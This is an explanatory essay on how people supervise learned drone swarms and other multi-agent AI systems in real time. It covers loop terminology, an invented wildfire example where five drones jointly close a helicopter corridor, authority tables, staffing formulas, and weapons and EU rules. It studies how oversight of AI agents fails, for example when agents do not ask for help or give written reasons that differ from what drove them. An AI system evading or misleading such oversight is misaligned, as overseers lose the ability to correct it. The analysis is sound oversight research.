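# Human-on-the-loop oversight of learned multi-agent systems in real time

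## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system acts by default while a person, the supervisor, watches and can intervene. Pilots supervise autopilots this way, and crews do the same with some air-defence weapons. The job gets harder when the system is a group of autonomous agents, such as drones, that learned their behaviour in training instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Such agents can act several times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each step. Their actions also take effect together, so a step that looks harmless on one drone may do harm when combined with its neighbours' steps. Whoever sets up the supervision has to settle which decisions still wait for a person, how many people the job needs, what software should stop the group when people are too slow, and how anyone will find out afterwards what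 happened.

Few researchers have directly studied people supervising learned multi-agent systems. The nearest evidence comes from robot swarms that follow written rules, from robotaxi fleets and weapons, and from teams of agents built on language models. How well this evidence applies to learned multi-agent systems depends on whether the system studied learned its behaviour and whether its agents coordinate. Robotaxis in a fleet, for instance, mostly drive independently of one another.

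### What happens if the person does nothing

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action, carries it out and takes in the result. A person is in the loop if the action needs their approval, so that it does not happen if the person does nothing. A person is on the loop if the action goes ahead unless they stop or change it. A person is out of the loop if the action goes ahead unchanged whatever they do.

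Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on the action, so it can vary within a single machine. A firefighting drone might map the ground unless its supervisor stops it, but wait for approval before it drops retardant. The supervisor is on the loop for the mapping and in the loop for the drop. If the radio link fails and the drone keeps mapping, the supervisor is out of the loop until the link returns, even if the operating manual describes the role as on the loop.

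A distracted supervisor who is in the loop delays the retardant drop, because the drone hovers until it gets approval, while one who is on the loop lets a mistake continue.

Machine-learning engineers also use "human in the loop" for people who label data or grade a model's outputs during training. This work helps make the system but doesn't determine who can stop it later.

Aviation makes a parallel distinction between management by consent, in which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and management by exception, in which it can start actions on its own. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was not critical. Some 78% had been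 surprised by their automation. These pilots flew single aircraft with scripted automation, and the approach they preferred may not be the one they perform well with. Still, anyone watching a fast group of agents routinely faces the conditions that moved these pilots toward management by exception.

### From undersea robots to weapons

The idea of grading how people and automation share control is older than the phrases "in", "on" and "out of the loop". Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remotely operated underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, and how that control changes with the degree of automation. A computer of the period could run a short stored routine, such as taking a nut off a bolt, while the operator watched with a stop button within reach.

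That work produced the "levels of automation". According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers proposed them to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The version that later writers usually reprint has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting and ignoring the person. The border between in and on the loop lies between two neighbouring levels in the middle. At the first, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, while at the next it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time.

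Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. According to the textbook, Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to provide any. The scale also doesn't cover groups, because it describes one person, one computer and one task. A designer can put every drone in a swarm at the same level without deciding anything about what the drones do together.

Military planners had been using "on the loop" for some years when Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the three terms into the public debate on autonomous weapons. The report, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, treats the three categories as already in use. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop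 weapons do so without human input or interaction.

Human Rights Watch then added a qualification that also matters well beyond weapons. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" includes systems that nominally have a person on the loop but are "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision is so limited". A footnote cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but thought oversight useless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The do-nothing test supports the same conclusion about limited supervision. If a stop command takes ten seconds to reach a drone, the supervisor is out of the loop for everything the drone does in that time. But the test alone does not identify Thurnher's operator, who could intervene but never really would, because it covers only the power to intervene and not the attention or knowledge needed to do so.

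Official terms do not correspond exactly to these. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) compared them with the terms in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" is the on-the-loop weapon, but its broader "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with or without a supervisor. Anyone comparing two policies has to check which arrangements each policy's terms cover.

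The distinction still organises military thinking. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and looks ahead to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That is a planned move from in the loop to on the loop, worded by who starts the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves a good deal to the word "critical". (US policy also requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", a legal standard that does not pick one of the three arrangements.)

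### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that determines what an agent does based on what it observes. In a scripted swarm, an engineer writes the rule, for example that each agent should keep a set distance from its neighbours, match their heading and steer away from obstacles. A learned policy comes from training. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted until the resulting behaviour scored well.

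Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a simulator. Amato (2024) describes the standard model of the cooperative case in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. At each step, all the agents act simultaneously, each choosing an action using only what it can observe locally. The environment then moves to a new state, and each agent receives a new observation. The team receives one shared reward, which the training program uses to shift the agents toward actions that raise it.

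Two expressions from that model hold most of what a supervisor needs to know about such a group. The chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ is

Pr(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

where a₁ to aₙ are the actions of all n agents. The next state depends on the actions together, so no agent's action has a fixed effect of its own. And the chance that the group takes a particular combination of actions is

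π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ),

where πᵢ is agent i's policy and hᵢ is that agent's own history of observations and actions. Each factor involves one agent's history and nothing else. The actions combine in the world, but no part of the running system chooses the combination.

Agents that decide separately can still act in concert because, in most designs, they train with more information than they later act on. A simulator can give the training program every agent's position and actions. One common design adds another network, called the critic, which uses this full view to estimate how good the group's situation or joint action is. Those estimates guide changes to each agent's policy. Once deployed, each agent acts on its own local observations and any messages the design allows. This is called centralized training with decentralized execution, and according to *Deep Reinforcement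 Learning* (2026) it is the dominant approach to cooperative problems. It complicates oversight because the critic, which evaluated the agents' actions as a group, no longer runs after deployment.

The aerial robots in *CALM* (2026) are a learned, coordinating group of this kind. They handle a basket together, each with a seven-jointed arm. All run the same policy with the same parameters, but they act differently because each robot feeds the policy its own readings from three consecutive time steps. The policy returns twelve numbers that set the robot's acceleration, roll and pitch rates, and arm joint targets.

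Other groups learn without any central view. In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a drone controller in a decentralized way and tested it in simulation on swarms of 10 to 100, where it completed 96% to 100% of its obstacle-course tasks. Each drone needed 1 to 10 milliseconds to choose an action. The same controller also flew real quadrotors, including eight through a series of gates in one indoor trial. In a simpler test, the swarm split into two subgroups to pass an approaching obstacle, then rejoined. The split emerged from training with a reward that covered spacing, alignment and collisions, among other things, and did not rely on a hand-tuned controller.

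Teams of language-model agents, in which several instances of a model divide up a job such as writing software, are a related case. Their behaviour is also learned, each agent sees only its own share of the files and messages, and their combined work can be something nobody asked for. But these agents learned mostly from text and usually did not train together for a shared reward, so any coordination comes largely from written instructions and messages in ordinary language. A supervisor can read those messages, whereas drones that exchange positions and velocities produce nothing comparable to read. However, an agent's written account of its reasons may not match what produced the action.

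A language-model agent may also take seconds or minutes over one step, and that step may be a large one, such as deleting a database. It is therefore practical for a person to approve selected steps one by one for a small team of such agents, but never for a swarm in flight. Evidence from these teams is more relevant to how errors pass between agents than to split-second joint movement.

### Sixty drones over a wildfire

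In an invented example, a fire service sends 60 survey drones over a wildfire to map its edge. All 60 carry the same learned policy, which was trained in a simulator with shared information. In the air, each drone acts on its own camera, its position and brief signals from nearby drones. Each drone chooses an action five times a second, so the group makes 300 choices a second, or 18,000 a minute.

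Even if a lone supervisor at a console took only one second to approve each choice, she would need five minutes to approve the choices made in one second of flight. She therefore cannot be in the loop for individual choices, but she can be in the loop for larger decisions, such as whether to send the group into the next valley, and on the loop for all the smaller ones. The number of drones one person can supervise this way, known as fan-out, is a separate calculation.

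Suppose, in the same invented case, that a firefighting helicopter reaches the fire through a corridor 300 metres wide. The corridor lies above the drones' usual height and below a layer of smoke, and the pilot needs a clear gap of 100 metres. The engineers have allowed any drone to climb up to 20 metres to escape heat, even into the corridor. This seems sensible, because one drone in the corridor always leaves at least 150 metres free on one side, and two drones always leave a gap of at least 100 metres.

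Then the fire flares beneath a row of five drones spaced 50 metres apart across the corridor. Each climbs a few metres, as its rules allow. The widest gap left is 50 metres, which is too narrow for the helicopter to get through with its water.

The five drones blocked the corridor through a compound action, an effect that many agents' actions produce together and that no single agent's action shows. No drone broke a rule, and none could have blocked the corridor alone, since one drone always leaves at least 150 metres free on one side. A check on each drone's own move would have passed all five.

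Compound actions are usually the reason for having a group, and are not in themselves a fault. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a team of quadrotors trained to coordinate flew outdoors with onboard laser sensors and computers and surrounded a fleeing drone among obstacles. The training aimed at this encirclement, which only the team as a whole could produce. A closed helicopter corridor has much the same geometry, but it is an effect nobody wanted.

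### Why joint behaviour is hard to audit as it happens

The most obvious difficulty is volume. In the invented example, the group makes more than a million choices an hour. A computer can store them all, but a person cannot read them as fast as they arrive. The number of possible combinations is far larger. If each drone had only seven possible moves (the six directions and hovering), the group would have 7⁶⁰ possible joint moves at every step, roughly a 5 followed by 50 zeros. Engineers can test what one drone does with each of its seven moves, but they can test only a negligible fraction of the combinations.

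There is also no written plan to compare the behaviour with. A learned policy of this sort produces only the next action, so a supervisor cannot look up where the drones will be in half a minute. Suppose that, in the simulator, climbing whenever a neighbour climbed kept the cameras level and earned reward. The hypothetical drones would then have a habit of rising in rows, and the engineers could have access to every parameter in the network without knowing about the habit.

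Designers can recover part of a plan. For patrols and exploration, Zhou and colleagues put conventional planning software above the learned policy. The planner hands out goals or regions, which a person could inspect, and the policy handles only local motion. Their controller also includes an attention mechanism, which weights each neighbour by how much it counts in the present choice, so an observer can look up which neighbours a drone was responding to. Both help, but the corridor in the example closed through local motion, which has no plan to inspect, and an observer who knows that a drone was responding to the drone on its left still can't tell from this that the row has become a wall. *Flying by Inference* (2026) describes the interpretability of learned swarm methods, and their behaviour on missions unlike those they trained for, as open challenges.

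Letting each member observe only part of a group helps the group scale up, but it also means that no member can report on the whole. Mahran, Gamal and colleagues (2026), in *Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters*, trained a coordinating policy with three quadcopters and then ran it, without retraining, in swarms of up to 250. Each quadcopter observed just two neighbours. The large swarms still converged, but they settled into a looser spread than small ones because so little information passed through the group. This effect depends on the size of the swarm, so a test with three quadcopters would not have shown it. In the wildfire case, no single drone has enough information to determine that the corridor is closed. A person or software has to work that out from the positions of several drones and the helicopter's route, which the drones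 may never have received.

An audit of individual agents can find no problems while the group is doing harm. The supervisor needs a measure of the group, such as the widest gap left in a corridor, and someone must think of that measure in advance. This is easy for a known corridor, but the screen may show nothing useful about an effect nobody foresaw.

Finally, each agent is part of the others' environment, so a change in one alters what the others face. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) shows this in a small experiment in which two real palm-sized quadrotors with learned policies chased a third. Thirty steps into a hundred-step trial, the researchers disabled one pursuer and left it stationary. The other switched from coordinated blocking to direct pursuit, although its policy had not changed. The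 disabled drone still limited where the quarry could go. The observation is qualitative and the team is tiny, but the result undermines any audit that examines the agents one at a time, because a record of how the second pursuer behaved with a working partner does not describe how it behaves without one.

The same sensitivity can be useful at a larger scale. When one drone in each of two subgroups failed during an exploration task, Zhou and colleagues found that the remaining six redistributed and still covered 98.2% of the area. A supervisor would have seen all six change course because two others had stopped, and would have had to work out in real time whether this was a recovery or a fault.

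Most research on people supervising swarms has used scripted behaviour. Scripted swarms also have compound actions, such as flocking, but an observer can read their rules and look there for the cause when something goes wrong. In comparisons by Zhou and colleagues, one rule-based controller succeeded in fewer than one in ten runs among dense obstacles. They could point to a likely cause in its rules, which was that repulsions from different obstacles conflicted and left drones stuck. When their own learned swarm formed the letter Y less accurately than the letters S and U, they could offer only a probable explanation, that local interactions work poorly at the point where the strokes meet.

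Findings from scripted swarms about people, such as how long they take to notice a problem or how many things they can follow at once, probably apply reasonably well to learned groups. Findings about how a scripted swarm responds to human intervention are less safe to apply, because an engineer can trace that response to a rule, while someone has to measure how a learned swarm responds.

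## Choosing which actions need approval first and which are only supervised

In the invented wildfire case, the supervisor approves a move into a new valley but only watches the drones' small adjustments. Someone has to decide before the flight which of the group's possible actions need approval. A single rule for all of them would not work, because the drones would hardly move if every action needed approval, and if none did, the supervisor would learn of serious decisions only as the drones carried them out.

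Each action falls under one of four kinds of authority. Under prior approval, the supervisor is in the loop, and the group cannot act until she approves. Under supervision with a veto, she is on the loop, and the group can act unless she stops it. Under pre-authorised limits, a person sets bounds of place, time, number and type of action beforehand, and the group acts alone within them. Under prohibition, the group may not take the action, and the supervisor cannot allow it during the flight.

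### Listing what the group can do

The team has to list the effects that the wildfire drones could have on the people, aircraft, land and information around them, because a learned policy has no ready-made list of manoeuvres. The network in each drone produces speeds and headings, and "climbing into the corridor" is only a name that people give to one result.

Engineers can find the effects of a single drone fairly easily by going through its permissions one by one, such as how high it may climb, where it may land and what it may transmit. For compound actions, they start with something the group could harm and work out which arrangement of drones would harm it even if each drone kept to its own rules. For the helicopter, that is a row of drones across its corridor. For the ground crew's radio, it might be 60 drones sending video at once, and for the map, half the group flying home to recharge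 within the same five minutes. Engineers can then simulate many flights and measure how often each effect occurs.

The list will still be incomplete, so its last entry should cover situations nobody anticipated. A cautious entry would sound an alarm for the supervisor and put the drones in a fallback state, such as hovering or landing, if the group's spread, height or crowding leaves the range that engineers saw in testing.

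### Rating the actions and assigning authority

The team next rates every item for severity, reversibility, frequency and intervention window. Severity means the worst credible outcome, not the usual one. Reversibility means what it would take to put things right afterwards. The team counts frequency across the whole group, because an action that each drone takes once an hour reaches the supervisor once a minute when 60 are flying. The intervention window is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm.

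These ratings resemble the ones in failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that scores possible failures for severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect. Users of that method often multiply the scores into one number, which would be a mistake here. On ten-point scales, a catastrophe that scores 10, 1 and 2 comes to 20, and so does a nuisance that scores 2, 5 and 2. It is safer to put each action through tests in a fixed order:

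1. If the worst outcome is severe and permanent, and the mission can do without the action, prohibit it.
2. If the worst outcome is severe or permanent but the mission needs the action, require prior approval. This works only if the decision comes up rarely enough for a person to study it and the group can wait safely. Otherwise, redesign the action until its worst outcome is tolerable, or leave the drones on the ground.
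3. If the outcome is recoverable, and the window is longer than the supervisor needs to notice, decide and get a command through, supervise the action with a veto.
4. If the outcome is recoverable but the window is too short or the decisions too many, set limits beforehand and have software enforce them.

The third test is the easiest to fudge, because a manual can describe a veto as supervision even when the action finishes in two seconds, too quickly for an operator to stop it.

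Here are four of the wildfire group's actions, with invented ratings:

| Action | Worst credible outcome | Putting it right | How often | Intervention window | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the next valley | Collision with a crewed aircraft | Impossible | Twice a day | Several minutes | Prior approval |
| Move 20 drones from one flank of the fire to the other | 20 minutes of missing map | Send them back | Six times an hour | Two minutes | Supervision with veto |
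| Adjust position, including short climbs to escape heat | Loss of one drone | Replace it | 300 times a second | Under a second | Pre-authorised limits |
| Close the helicopter corridor | No water reaches a trapped crew | Impossible | Rarely | A few seconds | Prohibition |

Moving the drones to another valley is the simple case, because waiting for approval does no harm. The supervisor needs perhaps ten minutes to check for other aircraft and for crews on the ground, and the drones keep mapping their current valley in the meantime.

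The move between flanks is harder to classify. Six approvals an hour, at 40 seconds each, would take only four minutes of the supervisor's time, which she can spare. But the fire keeps moving while she reads, and if she is busy with the valley, the request waits and the new flank goes unmapped. A veto suits this action better, because a needless move does little harm and the drones can fly back. A veto does require planning software above the learned policy to give her a proposal to review.

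The corridor needs a more complicated rule than the table suggests. Five climbs together closed it, although each stayed within the engineers' 20-metre limit, so the rule has to limit the number of drones in the corridor. Two drones always leave the helicopter enough room, but three evenly spaced drones leave gaps of only 75 metres. A workable rule would allow at most two drones, and none once a helicopter is on its way. The software needs every drone's position to enforce this. A drone that isn't allowed to climb must escape the heat some other way, and sometimes it will burn. By adopting the rule, the fire service accepts that it may lose a drone to keep the helicopter's path open, and a person should make that decision before the flight.

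### Whether asking first is always safer

Many people instinctively see prior approval as the safe option and everything else as a concession to speed. They have good reason to, because the action doesn't go ahead if the approver is absent or unsure, and a second look catches some mistakes.

A little algebra shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a proposed action is wrong with probability p and does harm H if it goes ahead. A reviewer whom the group asks beforehand catches a share q of the wrong actions, and a supervisor with a veto stops a share v of them in time. Asking first costs C per proposal on average, in delay and in good actions refused. Asking first is then better only if

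p × (q − v) × H > C.

For the invented move between flanks, suppose p is 5%, q is 90%, v is 70% and H is 20 minutes of lost mapping, all made-up values. The left side of the inequality is then 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds, so a 40-second review takes more time than it saves. For the valley, suppose the percentages are the same but the fire service would give up 10,000 minutes of mapping to avoid a collision. The left side is then 100 minutes, so a ten-minute review is well worthwhile. Approval loses this advantage if requests multiply and the reviewer starts approving them without proper checks, because q falls towards v and asking first soon only adds delay.

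The formula also assumes that a reviewer can miss errors but not introduce them. A case from Austin, Texas, undermines that assumption. It involved a robotaxi that ran on largely learned software and was not coordinating with other cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

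On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied, and nobody crashed.

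The car had correctly stopped until a remote worker answered its request for assistance. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and it has not reported what the worker could see or how long they had to look. Austin's school district had reported other such incidents since the start of the school year, and in December Waymo had told the federal road-safety regulator that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. One case can't establish an error rate, and correct answers from remote workers may well prevent many mistakes. But this case shows that a person's answer can release a machine that had rightly stopped, and that the quality of the answer is limited by what the person knows.

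The best figures on how people choose between approving actions and supervising them come from software engineering. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied its own coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve each action by default but can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

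The first pair of figures is measured per session and the second per turn, so they can't be subtracted or used to work out how many unapproved actions users later stopped. They are consistent with Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users move from approving steps to watching and stepping in. But it may also be that some users have set the product up the way they like it, and that experienced users attempt harder jobs that need more correction. An interruption doesn't necessarily mean that a user averted a disaster, since the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

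Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create "friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent and gains from less friction, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company, since the inequality above supports the same conclusion for actions that are frequent and easy to undo. Most actions in the company's data are of this kind. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by its business customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

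That 0.8% would be a poor guide for a group of agents. Anthropic could examine these calls only one at a time, without seeing how they combined, so each of the five climbs into the corridor would have counted as reversible. Claude Code users also mostly follow one piece of work, can read what the agent writes, and can test the result before releasing it. The figures cannot show whether a person watching 60 agents would interrupt the right ones at the right moment.

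Prior approval has a similar weakness with groups, because a supervisor who was asked about the five climbs one at a time would probably have approved them all. Prior approval helps with a compound action only when the request describes the combined effect.

### Remote assistance fits neither label

The Austin worker was not supervising the car in the sense used so far. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice and keeps control of the driving throughout.

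The do-nothing test gives a mixed result. While the car in Austin waited for an answer, the worker was close to being in the loop, but not fully in it, because the software could reject the worker's approval. When the car acts without asking, the staff are in practice out of the loop rather than on it, because they are not watching and so have no occasion to veto.

This arrangement lets a small staff serve a large fleet, but the software decides which cases reach a person. If it makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, it sends no request. Learned systems can make such mistakes, particularly in situations unlike their training, so requests may be missing where a person would help most. Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign of some calibration but cautions that the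 agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

The gap is wider for a coordinating group. A drone can ask only about what it observes, and in the corridor example each of the five drones observed heat below and clear air above, so none of them had anything to ask about. Advice on request can be useful for such a group, but someone or something also has to monitor the group as a whole. An entry for remote assistance in a table of authority should state what triggers a request, what the agent does while it waits, and whether it must follow the answer, because "in the loop" and "on the loop" each leave at least one of these unspecified.

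### What the rules require

In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government white paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term with no single fixed level. The appropriate level can differ even between functions of one weapon, which fits deciding for each action whether it needs prior approval or only supervision.

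The directive also sets something close to pre-authorised limits. Testing must show that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will break off or get further input from an operator. The directive doesn't apply to the wildfire drones because it excludes unarmed platforms.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping the "appropriate levels" wording from 2012 without clarifying it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the department's categories because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

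The text may already have changed, so anyone who has to comply should check for a newer version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rushed revision, and asked what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. On 16 September, Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still cited the 2023 directive.

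A provision of the 2026 defence act, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive's requirements. A Senate committee also wants to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That language is in a draft of the 2027 defence bill, which Congress had not passed by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

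Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This legal category includes AI in areas such as critical infrastructure, hiring and policing, but the Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risk, autonomy and context.

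Most of that describes a person on the loop who has the knowledge and the means to act. The Act requires something like prior approval in one narrow case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may generally act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the European Commission's proposal to postpone it along with other duties, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the high-risk duties moved back by 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products or serving as their safety components. Even then, Article 14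 might not apply directly to a civilian drone group, because the Act leaves most requirements for unmanned aircraft to aviation law.

Both texts set a standard but leave the designer to decide which actions need approval first and which are only supervised. A fire service could therefore comply with Article 14 and still put the corridor in the wrong category.

### The argument over meaningful human control

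Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", and Bloomberg says the Pentagon's wording falls far short of it. The phrase is attractive but vague, since people can claim that nearly any arrangement involving a person meets it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), adapting a theory of moral responsibility to set two conditions. "Tracking" requires that the system's behaviour respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and recognises their responsibility for it.

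A system can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions while acting faster than anyone could approve, and it can fail both even when a person approves every step. The corridor case fails on tracking because the drones responded to heat rather than to the most important reason, the helicopter's need to get through. It may well fail on tracing too, because the engineers understood one drone's climb and the supervisor understood the mission, but possibly nobody understood that the drones tended to rise in rows.

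The main worry about supervision in name only is that it misplaces blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 described a similar danger in military targeting. Army Times quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

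Official texts can make this worse by assigning responsibility without considering whether the person responsible has the power to act. Bloomberg reports that the US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. This keeps someone answerable and gives commanders a reason to refuse tools they don't understand, but it doesn't give them the means to stop a mistake.

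Defenders of autonomy reply that people can control a group in advance by deciding where it may go, for how long, in what numbers and to do what. This is largely right for fast groups, most of whose actions can't be controlled any other way. A limit set after a week of thought may also reflect better judgement than a veto decision made in three seconds.

But the thermostat works because its owner knows what the boiler will do at each setting. With a learned group, the person who sets the limits knows much less about what the agents will do within them. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that statistical AI systems can produce substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in their inputs. Limits that worked in a hundred test flights may therefore work less well over a fire that burns a little differently. In the corridor example,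 the harm occurred entirely within the authorised 20-metre limit.

Setting limits beforehand is control to the extent that the limits bound the agents' combined effect and whoever sets them has evidence of how the group behaves within them. It also moves responsibility to whoever sets the limits. If five drones close the corridor in a few seconds, the person who signed a limit for single drones but none for the group should answer for it. To make that possible, each entry in the table of authority needs a name and a date, and someone has to review the entry whenever engineers retrain the policy or the group goes somewhere new.

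## Working out how many agents one person can supervise

A table of authority settles which decisions go to a person, but not how many people a shift needs to make them. For the invented wildfire group, these decisions include requests from individual drones, such as whether to climb or turn back after losing sight of the ground. The usual starting point is a short formula that robotics researchers proposed in the early 2000s.

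### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and it needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with one robot's request or problem. Once she has helped one robot, the supervisor has the whole of its neglect time free before it needs her again, and in that time she can help NT / IT other robots. Counting the first robot as well gives the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance:

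fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

Suppose each drone in the invented group needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes. Twenty minutes is 1,200 seconds, so the fan-out is 1,200 / 30 + 1 = 41. The group's 60 drones are therefore too many for one person to look after, but apparently well within the capacity of two.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) derives the same expression as an upper bound. It applies to identical robots that work independently, so that one robot's performance does not depend on another's. Robots that coordinate do not meet this condition, because they are designed to depend on one another. When two learned quadrotors chased a third and one of the pursuers stopped, the other changed how it flew, so a neglect time measured on a single drone may be wrong for the same drone in a group. For a learned group,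 engineers would do better to simulate the whole group and count the requests it generates.

Neglect time also depends on what the operator will accept. A fire service that accepts a ten-minute-old map can ignore its drones for longer than one that wants the map updated every two minutes. Olsen and Goodrich point out that denser obstacles shorten neglect time, and that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, which may not help the job. People who distrust a robot also shorten neglect time by stepping in sooner than they need to. Interaction time is hard to measure too, because most of it is spent thinking rather than pressing buttons. Crandall and colleagues include a switching interval at the start of each interaction, during which the operator is still working out the situation and the robot's performance may be getting worse.

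These uncertainties are a reason to measure fan-out directly, and Olsen and Goodrich suggest two ways to do it. Experimenters can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. Or they can give a person more robots than anyone could use and count, at intervals, how many are working acceptably. Either method can underestimate how many robots the person could supervise if the task has no room for more, for instance because robots get in each other's way.

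### Allowing for the time drones spend waiting

A fan-out of 41 leaves the supervisor no spare time. Helping 41 drones for 30 seconds each takes 20.5 minutes, exactly the length of one drone's cycle of neglect and help. She can keep this up only if the drones request help one at a time, at even intervals, and she notices each request immediately.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the missing waiting time (WT) to the formula:

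fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A vehicle waits in a queue when the person is busy with another vehicle. It also waits when the person is free but has not noticed the problem, which the researchers call a loss of situation awareness. (They count the time a person spends deciding what to do about a vehicle as part of the interaction.)

Their experiment put 12 people, mostly with military or piloting experience, in charge of four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones were scripted and independent of one another. Waits due to unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. Including all the waiting reduced the predicted fan-out in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The 36% drop came at the most automated setting, where the software armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.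 So people on the loop overlooked drones that needed attention even when the software did most of the routine work.

More help from the software did not always reduce waiting. At the second-highest setting, the software flagged busy periods in advance and suggested changes to the schedule. People became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. With only three people at each setting, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 264 and 35 seconds is large. It matters for staffing because an extra supervisor shortens a queue but may be no faster than her colleagues at noticing a problem that raises no alert.

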